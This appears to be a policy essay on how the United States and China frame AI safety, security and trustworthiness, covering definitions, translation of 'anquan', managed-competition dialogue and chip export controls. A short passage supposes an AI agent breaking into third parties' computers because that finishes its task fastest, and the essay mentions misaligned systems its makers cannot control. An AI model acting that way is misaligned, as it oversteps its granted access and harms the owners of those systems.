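# AI Safety as a Security Matter in the Rivalry Between the United States and China

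## What safe, secure and trustworthy AI means in dealings between rivals

The United States and China have the world's largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and each government treats the other as its chief rival in the technology. Both also have reason to fear AI systems that fail, help criminals, or set off a crisis neither government wants. On 15 May 2024 the US National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, addressed both the rivalry and the shared dangers in a short statement about a meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva the day before. The statement summarised most of the policy in three points: AI systems should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the two countries need "open lines of communication" on AI risk and safety, and keeping those lines open is an important part of "responsibly managing competition".

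### The wording of May 2024

The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" was already standard in Washington, and President Biden had used it in the title of an executive order in October 2023. A year later, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he listed a United Nations resolution among the texts that American norms for such AI should agree with, and told his agencies that the United States must lead the world in developing it. The phrase therefore described both a standard for everyone and a field in which the United States meant to come first. The Geneva statement has a similar tension between inviting China to share a standard and accusing it of breaching one. American officials called for "global consensus" on the basis of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in the same meeting they complained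 of the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

On communication, the Council wrote only that the United States "affirmed the need to maintain" open lines. It did not specify who would speak to whom, how often, or which events either side would have to report. The sentence also did not commit anyone in Beijing. The meeting produced no joint statement, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published by China-US Focus, a commentary site on relations between the two countries.

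The phrase "responsibly managing competition" implies that the two countries will compete. Communication is a way to keep that competition within bounds, and China-US Focus linked the wording to the Biden administration's wider effort to build "guardrails" against military conflict. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, expected the channel to help the two countries find areas for joint work while they competed in others. The phrase does not define how much competition is responsible, so American officials could count their limits on selling advanced chips to China as part of well-managed competition, even though the Chinese government regarded those limits as far too broad.

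### Where safety and security part, and where they meet

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accident, failure, unintended behaviour or misuse. AI security, in the narrow sense, means protecting AI systems from theft and attack. In *此安全非彼安全* (2026), Xingyu Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, borrows a distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns a system harming its surroundings and security concerns the surroundings harming the system.

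If a hospital's AI model recommends wrong doses for children because its training data included too few of them, that is a failure of safety alone. Nobody attacked the model, and better security would not have prevented the errors. If a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, the owner has suffered a serious failure of security, even though the model still works as before and nobody is harmed that day. Harm may follow later, when the thief uses the model. The 2024 White House memorandum classes weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it substantially cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities.

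AI safety and AI security need different tools, because a safeguard that works well against accidents may be useless against an opponent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. The receiver calculates it again, and if noise has altered the text, the two numbers differ. But an adversary who rewrites the message can also calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

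Safety and security overlap in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If an agent breaks into a third party's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its task, the developer sees a safety failure, since the behaviour was unintended, while the owner of the computers sees a break-in. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intention, classing unintended harm as a safety matter and deliberate attack as a security matter, but that test gives no clear answer when a machine pursues an attack that no person intended. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats agents that turn against the systems in which they operate as a security problem. Its agenda is based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, although several of its writers disclose that they work for firms selling the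 kind of services it recommends.

If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing will see an intrusion from an American source. They may not know for some time whether anyone ordered it.

Whether misuse belongs under safety or security is also disputed. Someone who asks a chatbot for help creating a computer virus has stolen nothing from the developer and may not have broken through any defence. The 2024 memorandum and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, an expert assessment, both put malicious use under safety. Lin and colleagues trace the report's broad usage to the field's early concern with protecting humanity from very powerful systems, but they would prefer to keep "safety" for unintended harm. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss "AI safety" and then discover that only one of them expected to discuss cyberattacks.

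### The American definitions and their replacement

The White House's October 2024 memorandum, known as NSM-25, gave the US government formal definitions of AI safety and AI security. It defined AI safety as the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce the harm AI can do to individuals and society, whether because someone misuses a model or applies it to the wrong task, or because the model breaks down, causes an accident or does something nobody intended. The definition covers larger systems built around a model as well as the model itself. It defined AI security as a set of practices to protect AI systems, including their training data and models, from cyber and physical attack, theft and damage. The memorandum mentions trustworthiness repeatedly but does not include it in its list of definitions.

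NSM-25 is no longer in force. President Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum keeps a narrow definition of AI security: protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design to deployment. It defines neither AI safety nor trustworthiness. Four other properties appear instead:

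- reliability, the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions;
- robustness, the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use;
- steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives;
- controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

The concern remains even though the word is missing. Many safety researchers fear exactly this kind of system, one that its operators cannot steer or correct, and the White House told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, reads the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June 2026 as signs of greater caution after a period in which the administration had left AI companies relatively free. Still, the definitions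 have changed. The 2024 definitions were based on harm to individuals and society, whereas the 2026 definitions mainly concern whether a system performs as its operators require.

The June 2026 order also uses "security" in the wider sense now common in government, which is countering AI dangers to national security. Its title refers to promoting AI innovation "and Security". According to *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the order set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, or what they could do to other people's computers. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum in which "AI security" meant protecting the model, so anyone comparing American documents has to check which sense applies.

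### What "trustworthy" adds

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on an AI system. It differs from trust, since people may rely on a bad system or refuse a good one. The fullest official American account comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

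| Characteristic | What it asks of a system |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It meets the needs of its intended use and performs without failure under given conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised access and use, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
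| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It respects autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting observation |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination |

In this list, "safe" and "secure" are already parts of "trustworthy", so the third adjective in the American formula adds reliability, accountability, explanation, privacy and fairness. Some of these are hard to agree on across a political divide. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and that the relation between risk and accountability varies with legal and social setting. A government might accept a common test for dangerous malfunctions but still reject an American account of privacy or fairness.

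NIST describes validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. It warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another: a system that explains itself well may reveal private data, and the most accurate model may be the hardest to interpret. It calls trustworthiness "a social concept", only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment instead of combining the characteristics into a score. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every test result for a system and still disagree about whether to rely on it.

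The list also reflects the government that produced it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST has put the framework under revision. The Trump administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence (SI)", and NIST (2026) used that name in a bulletin of 9 November 2026, when it published a draft glossary of terms for attacks on such systems and defences against them.

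### One Chinese word for both

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It forms part of the terms for cybersecurity, data security, functional safety in machinery, and national security.

The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translation from English can lose the distinction. A translator of "safe and secure" can repeat *anquan* or use a related word such as "reliable", which NIST lists as a different property. Zhao gives more awkward cases. Engineers speak of "security-informed safety" when they use knowledge of possible attacks to test whether a machine is safe; in Chinese this can become something like "*anquan* that is aware of *anquan*". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *anquan* does not show the difference between the two names.

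A translator working from Chinese into English must render *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) as either "AI safety" or "AI security", and each is narrower than the original. An American who reads "AI safety" may picture laboratory tests for malfunction when the Chinese writer also had foreign attacks in mind, or may read a military worry into a plea for careful engineering when the term is translated as "AI security".

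Zhao is mainly concerned with engineers, and his example of a self-driving car shows how the loss can do damage. The maker argues that it has built in a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car's sensors register obstacles. This security weakness defeats the maker's argument that the car is safe. If the review documents label everything as "*anquan* problems", the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask who might tamper with the updates.

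Zhao complains that Chinese specialists must explain the difference between safety and security each time, because their vocabulary has no settled terms for it. He proposes using *anbao* (安保), which already covers the protection of people and projects, for security and keeping *anquan* for safety. Laws and standards would keep their official names. The proposal has no official standing. He also suggests putting the English word in brackets the first time either idea appears, which would take negotiators almost no effort. Some ambiguity would remain, because English speakers themselves differ on whether misuse belongs under safety or security.

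### Security as a political claim

Calling something a security matter can change what a government is able to do about it. Scholars of international relations use the word securitisation for the process by which a political actor persuades an audience that something is an existential threat, and that it warrants exceptional measures the audience would otherwise refuse. NSPM-11 partly fits this definition. President Trump presents a threat to the armed forces and, behind them, "the American way of life". The threat comes from competitors who, in the words of the White House, use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and from any company or adversary able to disable a system on which American forces depend. In response, Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though ending a contract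 is an ordinary power of any large customer. The audience is also hard to identify, because the memorandum is addressed to officials, who must carry it out whether or not they are persuaded, while companies, Congress and the public are left to judge the claim for themselves. NSPM-11 is therefore a clear example of security framing, in which a government presents an issue chiefly as a matter of national security, but it is doubtful whether it amounts to securitisation.

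### Dialogue, incident channels and unofficial talks

The "lines of communication" in the May 2024 statement could mean several arrangements. One is an official dialogue, such as the Geneva meeting. Delegations in an official dialogue speak for their governments, so they can make commitments but tend to speak cautiously and under instructions.

An incident channel is a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. It has to work at short notice, so both sides need to know in advance whom to contact and what counts as an incident. In NSPM-11, the White House describes AI incident response as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether from malfunction or attack. An agent that performs very well and breaks into someone else's network fits that description poorly, although a rival government would urgently want an explanation. In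 June 2024, China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis links between the two countries had run into problems.

Unofficial dialogue, often called Track II, brings together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. China-US Focus expected such talks to remain the most productive kind on military uses of AI. Participants had clarified terms, worked through case studies and, most usefully in its view, simulated conflicts involving AI. They can admit that they have been using *anquan* and "safety" to mean different things without conceding anything on behalf of a state, but they cannot promise that either government will answer the other's calls.

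## The case for competing while talking about AI risk

Managed competition is the policy of competing hard while using talks and agreed limits to keep rivalry from turning into conflict. Officials in the Biden and second Trump administrations and several researchers in Washington have defended versions of it. They disagree about what talks with China should achieve, but they give mostly the same reasons for holding them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, set out those reasons in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

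### How the argument runs

Sullivan expects the rivalry to continue. In office he worked to keep the United States ahead in AI, and he expected the race to "only continue to heat up" in military, intelligence and commercial uses, and over whose models other countries adopt. He sees China's export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, as a sign of how sharp the competition had become by late 2025. If he is right, a government that puts off discussing AI dangers until relations improve may wait a very long time.

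Some of those dangers threaten both countries. Terrorists could use AI to paralyse power or water systems, or to design biological weapons that evade detection and treatment. AI trading programs could crash a market. Sullivan can also imagine a powerful misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, eventually threatening humanity. Neither government would gain from any of this, so each has a selfish reason to want the other to prevent it.

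The two governments could also misread each other, a danger separate from hostility. Sullivan notes that relying more on AI leaves armed forces less time to make decisions, and that an AI system could start a conflict inadvertently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gave VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the civilian example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If officials in the injured country mistook it for a deliberate attack, they might retaliate. Even a hostile government can want its rival to know that an event was an accident, so communication can reduce this danger even where it doesn't reduce hostility.

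Supporters add that talks take little effort and require no concessions. A delegation can describe how its country tests AI models without handing any over, and its government can keep restricting chip sales. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter export controls, as saying that even escalating those controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Sullivan thinks the competition makes diplomacy essential, because two governments that race without discussing the risks are more likely to cause the accidents that both fear.

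The claim that talks demand little of either country is the easiest to challenge, and Sullivan supplies the evidence. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan doubts that any reasonable person would argue the opposite, yet the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreement would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. The talks therefore took a good deal of senior officials' time and had a diplomatic drawback for China. Sullivan draws the more hopeful lesson that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing. Both readings fit the episode, and together they suggest that talks are slow but their drawbacks are manageable.

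### The Biden years

Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, summarised Biden's China policy in May 2022 as "invest, align, compete", meaning that the United States would invest in its strength at home, align its efforts with those of its allies, and compete with China. Talking with Beijing was not one of the three, but Blinken said separately that his government wanted neither conflict nor a new cold war and stood ready for more direct communication. Talks were thus a safeguard on the policy rather than a central part of it.

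Biden's executive order of October 2023, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was the domestic side of the policy. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, so a safety measure already relied on a security power. The order also told NIST, the standards body, to write guidance on testing. American diplomats who asked China to take AI risk seriously could point to rules that bound their own companies. They lost that example when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. MacCarthy and Schonander think the executive order of June 2026 again gives the administration something to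 offer in talks, though its voluntary framework is a weaker example than the duty to report.

In March 2024 the United States used the same three adjectives at the United Nations, where it led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution does not bind governments, and it applies only to AI "in the non-military domain", which leaves out weapons, targeting, military intelligence and command. That exclusion probably helped it win so many sponsors, but it means the resolution does not cover the uses of AI that Sullivan fears could lead to inadvertent war.

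The United States had a different document for military uses, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. "Responsible" has a fairly definite meaning in the declaration. Armed forces should use AI in line with international law and within a responsible human chain of command. Senior officials should oversee the applications with the most serious consequences, and operators should understand the systems' limits. Developers should test the systems throughout their working lives, and operators should be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

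The word therefore had different meanings in different American texts. In the declaration, responsibility concerns how a country's armed forces build and use their own systems, whatever a rival does, while in "responsibly managing competition" it concerns how two governments deal with each other. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding, but China did not. At the end of Biden's term, the two rivals had both sponsored a text on civilian AI and had agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. For the rest of military AI, the United States had a code of conduct that China had not accepted.

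It is unclear how much weight the declaration carries in Washington in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) describes this as an understanding between the two presidents and does not link it to the declaration.

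### Bessent's speech of November 2026

After a cybersecurity scare, the White House returned to a narrow version of the argument, based on a danger that came from neither government. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors".

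Bessent gave a broader version on 10 November 2026, at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI, would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned his listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

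Nearly every step of Sullivan's argument appears here: continuing rivalry, dangers common to both countries, misunderstanding as a separate problem, and talks that leave the competition in place. Bessent treated trade in much the same way. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, quotes him as saying that the American objective is "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to depend less on China without cutting ties. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) quotes him as adding that his wish for a more balanced relationship "does not reflect hostility".

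The wording differs from that of May 2024 in several places.

| Subject | National Security Council, May 2024 | Bessent, November 2026, in the reported passages |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | AI | Superintelligence, or SI |
| The standard for systems | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Testing before release, with human judgment in command |
| Communication | The United States "affirmed the need to maintain" open lines | Both sides have agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents |
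| Competition | "Responsibly managing competition" | Reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" |
| Other countries | A call for "global consensus" | A dialogue between two countries |
| China's conduct | A complaint about misuse of AI by the PRC | A general warning about differing interests |

Bessent kept the idea of competing while communicating, and was more specific about the communication. He reported an agreement and named the events that would trigger use of the channel. He dropped the call for a worldwide standard, and with it the goal of trustworthiness, which includes contested matters such as privacy and fairness. Engineers from two political systems can more easily discuss testing and human control. The narrower agenda is more practical, but it excludes other countries from talks about systems their citizens also use.

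Earlier in 2026 Bessent had put the priorities much more starkly. In June he called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". A believer in managed competition can hold these views and still want talks. But someone who takes the September remark literally should refuse any agreement that slows American companies even slightly, because no reduction in risk could make up for losing the lead. Bessent's case for talks therefore depends far more than Sullivan's on the claim that they would do little to reduce America's lead.

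His speech is consistent with this, since he made no commitment to limit the pace of AI development, according to The Yeshiva World's *"NO ILLUSIONS": Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On "Superintelligence"* (2026). In a CBS interview that month, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Biden's officials had used "guardrails" for arrangements that keep a rivalry from becoming a war, whereas Trump was talking about rules for AI development. A president can therefore reject rules for AI development and still make arrangements to prevent a war.

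### What supporters want from the talks

McGuire makes the most ambitious proposal. He writes that one goal should be AI safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Such a deal would resemble arms control and directly reduce the danger from what the two countries build.

Sullivan sees some merit in the comparison with nuclear weapons, since it shows that rivals can limit a dangerous technology even at the height of a cold war. He also gives several reasons why AI is harder:

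- Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but they cannot count algorithms or easily discover everything that one can do.
- The line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear. The same AI model can advance research and help to kill people.
- Arms control dealt mainly with states threatening states, whereas AI risk includes terrorists and misaligned systems.
- In the United States, competing private companies develop the technology, so the government cannot settle matters alone.
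- Experts disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will advance. Nuclear negotiators basically knew what they were dealing with.

The strongest objection to McGuire's goal is that compliance would be hard to check. A country that kept to a limit on development would want proof that its rival was doing the same, and a secret breach could bring a large advantage. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

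Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has a different aim. He thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would define red lines, meaning acts that each regards as intolerable and would expect the other to prevent. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and use by third parties. Both countries would have to state their red lines in advance and answer questions when something went wrong, but neither would have to build less capable systems.

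In an article Brookings published in July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander say this too is more than the next phase of talks can deliver. They want specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for dealing with three technical problems: models that help with cyberattacks; models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use; and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them afterwards.

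They insist that the exchange should not be a negotiation. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, to describe an arrangement in which each country acts for its own reasons, tells the other what it is doing, and does not make its safeguards depend on a concession. Their model is the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. Both sides already favoured keeping humans in control, so neither president needed the other's agreement as a reason for his own, and officials negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. This arrangement avoids the problem of verification, since a country that promised nothing in exchange cannot cheat.

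MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude several disputes from the talks, including export controls and Chinese access to the leading American models. Their position on open models is more awkward. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and alter them without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. The two authors would let engineers work together on that problem, but they would not let American officials press China to restrict such models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. If the engineers found no remedy, the diplomats could ask for nothing further under these rules.

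The September agreement on an alert channel includes part of what Triolo wanted, but it does not settle the argument, because MacCarthy and Schonander had also allowed for a promise to make urgent contact outside scheduled meetings. Accounts of the agreement describe no red lines or limits on development.

Much of the disagreement depends on which safeguards a country would adopt alone. A government that learns how to stop terrorists from misusing its models has every reason to do so, whatever its rival decides, so exchanging methods may be enough. Other safeguards delay a model's release. If testing a model for six more months would let a competitor move ahead, each country may want both to wait but refuse to wait alone. Only a reciprocal commitment of the kind McGuire describes would solve that problem, and parallel action excludes such commitments by design. Supporters who expect the main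 dangers to come from criminals and accidents can reasonably settle for parallel action, but those who think the race itself makes developers careless have reason to want a reciprocal commitment.

### Whether talks take the place of restraint

The main objection to managed competition is that governments can use talks as a substitute for restraint. A government under pressure to slow its companies, or to limit its armed forces' use of AI, can answer that it is already discussing the matter with China. Meetings are visible and easier to arrange than limits on development, which are costly and may be unpopular with the industry. The public might then believe that officials were reducing the danger when they were mostly talking about it.

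Events in November 2026 gave the objection some support. Washington stepped up its efforts to keep AI technology from China only days before the Shenzhen summit. At the summit, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026). Neither the curbs nor the reported pledge limited what American companies may build. Supporters can fairly answer that the policy is working as they described, with the United States competing and talking at the same time.

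The talks probably did not lead the United States to drop any limits on AI that it was about to impose in 2026. Trump says he avoids strict rules because he fears falling behind China, and he would have that fear with or without a dialogue. To show that the talks had replaced restraint, a critic would need an example of a limit that officials intended to impose and then abandoned because a dialogue made it seem unnecessary. That could still happen under a government more inclined to regulate.

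Supporters can also point to the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run for seven years. Two American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than "mutual trust". Both governments worry about hackers, terrorists and drifting into an unintended war. Participants can look for overlap between the two countries' policies while their governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability". They also have time, which officials lack, for what he called "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies".

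Hass described the progress as jagged, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvements. He was much harsher about the Biden administration's single official dialogue on AI, which he called "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. The contrast suggests that preparation matters more than good relations between governments. It also qualifies the claim that talks take little effort, since useful ones seem to need years of patient work by experts.

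The dialogue is good evidence that rivals can keep talking without trust, through changes of government and periods of high tension. It is much weaker evidence that talking leads to restraint. Hass and Edelman are judging their own project, and neither named a system that a government delayed or a military use that it gave up because of the meetings.

MacCarthy and Schonander answer more directly that restraint has to come later. They write that red lines and limits on releasing models might eventually enter the official talks, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Edelman's experience suggests that interest can keep a conversation going without trust, but their sequence implies that binding limits will need some. But Sullivan recalls that governments took years to devise the controls and inspections for nuclear weapons, and he describes the advance of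 AI as breathtakingly fast. If confidence has to come first, the two countries may agree on limits only after their companies have built and released the systems that most needed them.

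## The case for keeping ahead as the best protection

Supporters of managed competition want to protect the American lead in AI while the two governments talk. Other American officials and politicians treat the lead itself as the protection. Bessent put this view most starkly in September 2026, when he warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The view also has support in Congress. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opening a hearing on chip exports on 3 December with the words "Nothing is more important than national security". The committee titled the hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage".

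### How a lead could protect a country

The argument begins with the power to set standards. In the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would ensure that America "sets the technological gold standard worldwide". A leading country can set standards without persuading anyone, because countries that need its technology have to accept its conditions. For example, Chinese companies that want to buy certain American chips must screen their own customers and control who uses the chips remotely. No United Nations resolution has imposed anything so specific. A country that falls behind loses this power and may have to accept its rival's preferred standards, for instance on surveillance.

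The argument next compares a misbehaving American model with an attack by a hostile government that has a better one. The American company usually wants to repair its model, and American officials can press it to do so, while the hostile government has no wish to stop the harm. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already in use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The claim is plausible for cyberattacks because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses, and whoever has it first can repair software before others learn to break it.

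The comparison is weakest for systems that their makers cannot control, because an American system of that kind would threaten Americans no matter how far China lagged behind.

The third step is that if both governments promise to limit their models and only one keeps the promise, that one falls behind and is no safer. Inspectors cannot easily check such a promise, as Sullivan also says. A purely domestic rule is more lopsided still, because it places no limits on the rival. People who accept all three steps conclude that preserving the lead is a safety policy, and that any measure that slows American companies reduces safety as well as costing money. They can add that a comfortable lead gives developers time to test carefully, although companies may not use it that way.

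An official in Beijing could use each of these steps to argue that China must lead, because none of them is specific to the United States. The argument for American leadership therefore also needs the premise that the United States would use superior AI more responsibly. Trump makes a similar claim in his June 2026 memorandum when he accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. For anyone who doubts that premise, the argument gives both countries a reason to race.

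### From the revoked order to Shenzhen

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July, his advisers cited the order as the source of "the President's vision of global AI dominance". The Plan opens with Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security.

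The Plan also addresses the risks of AI. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the Plan's section on government evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), which "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also mentions attempts to corrupt a model's training data and a call for better responses to cyber incidents.

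The White House's reason for these evaluations follows from the argument for leadership. Because the United States is ahead, the dangers in its own models will probably soon appear in its adversaries' models, so testing American models gives early warning of foreign ones. A safety researcher and a defence planner could want the same test, but the planner has less reason to care about harms that no adversary could exploit, such as a medical model that fails certain patients.

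The Plan tells the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, a question of political influence more than of accidents. It also treats technical standards as part of the contest, calling for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write them.

Trump applied the same reasoning to global rules when he addressed leaders of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned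 that far-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the absence of such governance an "enormous risk" the day before.

Taken literally, Trump's opposition to "anything to control" AI would rule out American rules too, but he has been less strict in practice. His administration has a voluntary framework for assessing models' cyber abilities, and he discussed AI with Xi later the same day. He appears to reject rules that an international body would make for everyone, but to accept arrangements that he can negotiate himself and that leave American companies free to advance.

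### Chips and the H200 ceiling

Developers need enormous computing power to train the best models, and a few companies design the chips that supply it. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can stop them at a border more easily than ideas. American export controls aim to keep China from getting enough advanced chips to match the leading American models. Most of the history below comes from Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

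| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips to China |
| 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch chips that companies had designed to fall just below them, and covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Extended licensing to the whole world, under a Biden rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
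| Late 2025 | Allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 to China |
| January 2026 | Set the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of advanced chips, required licences for more countries, and formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule |

The H200 is a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets two limits for chips sold to China. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), a score for its computing power, must be below 21,000, and its memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials now decide case by case on applications to sell chips that meet both limits, and by default refuse the rest.

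The seller must also show that its exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. A company may sell China at most half as many of a given chip, such as Nvidia's H200, as it ships to customers in the United States. The rule therefore allows China's computing power to grow, provided that America's grows faster. Officials wrote that they wanted to keep China's capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

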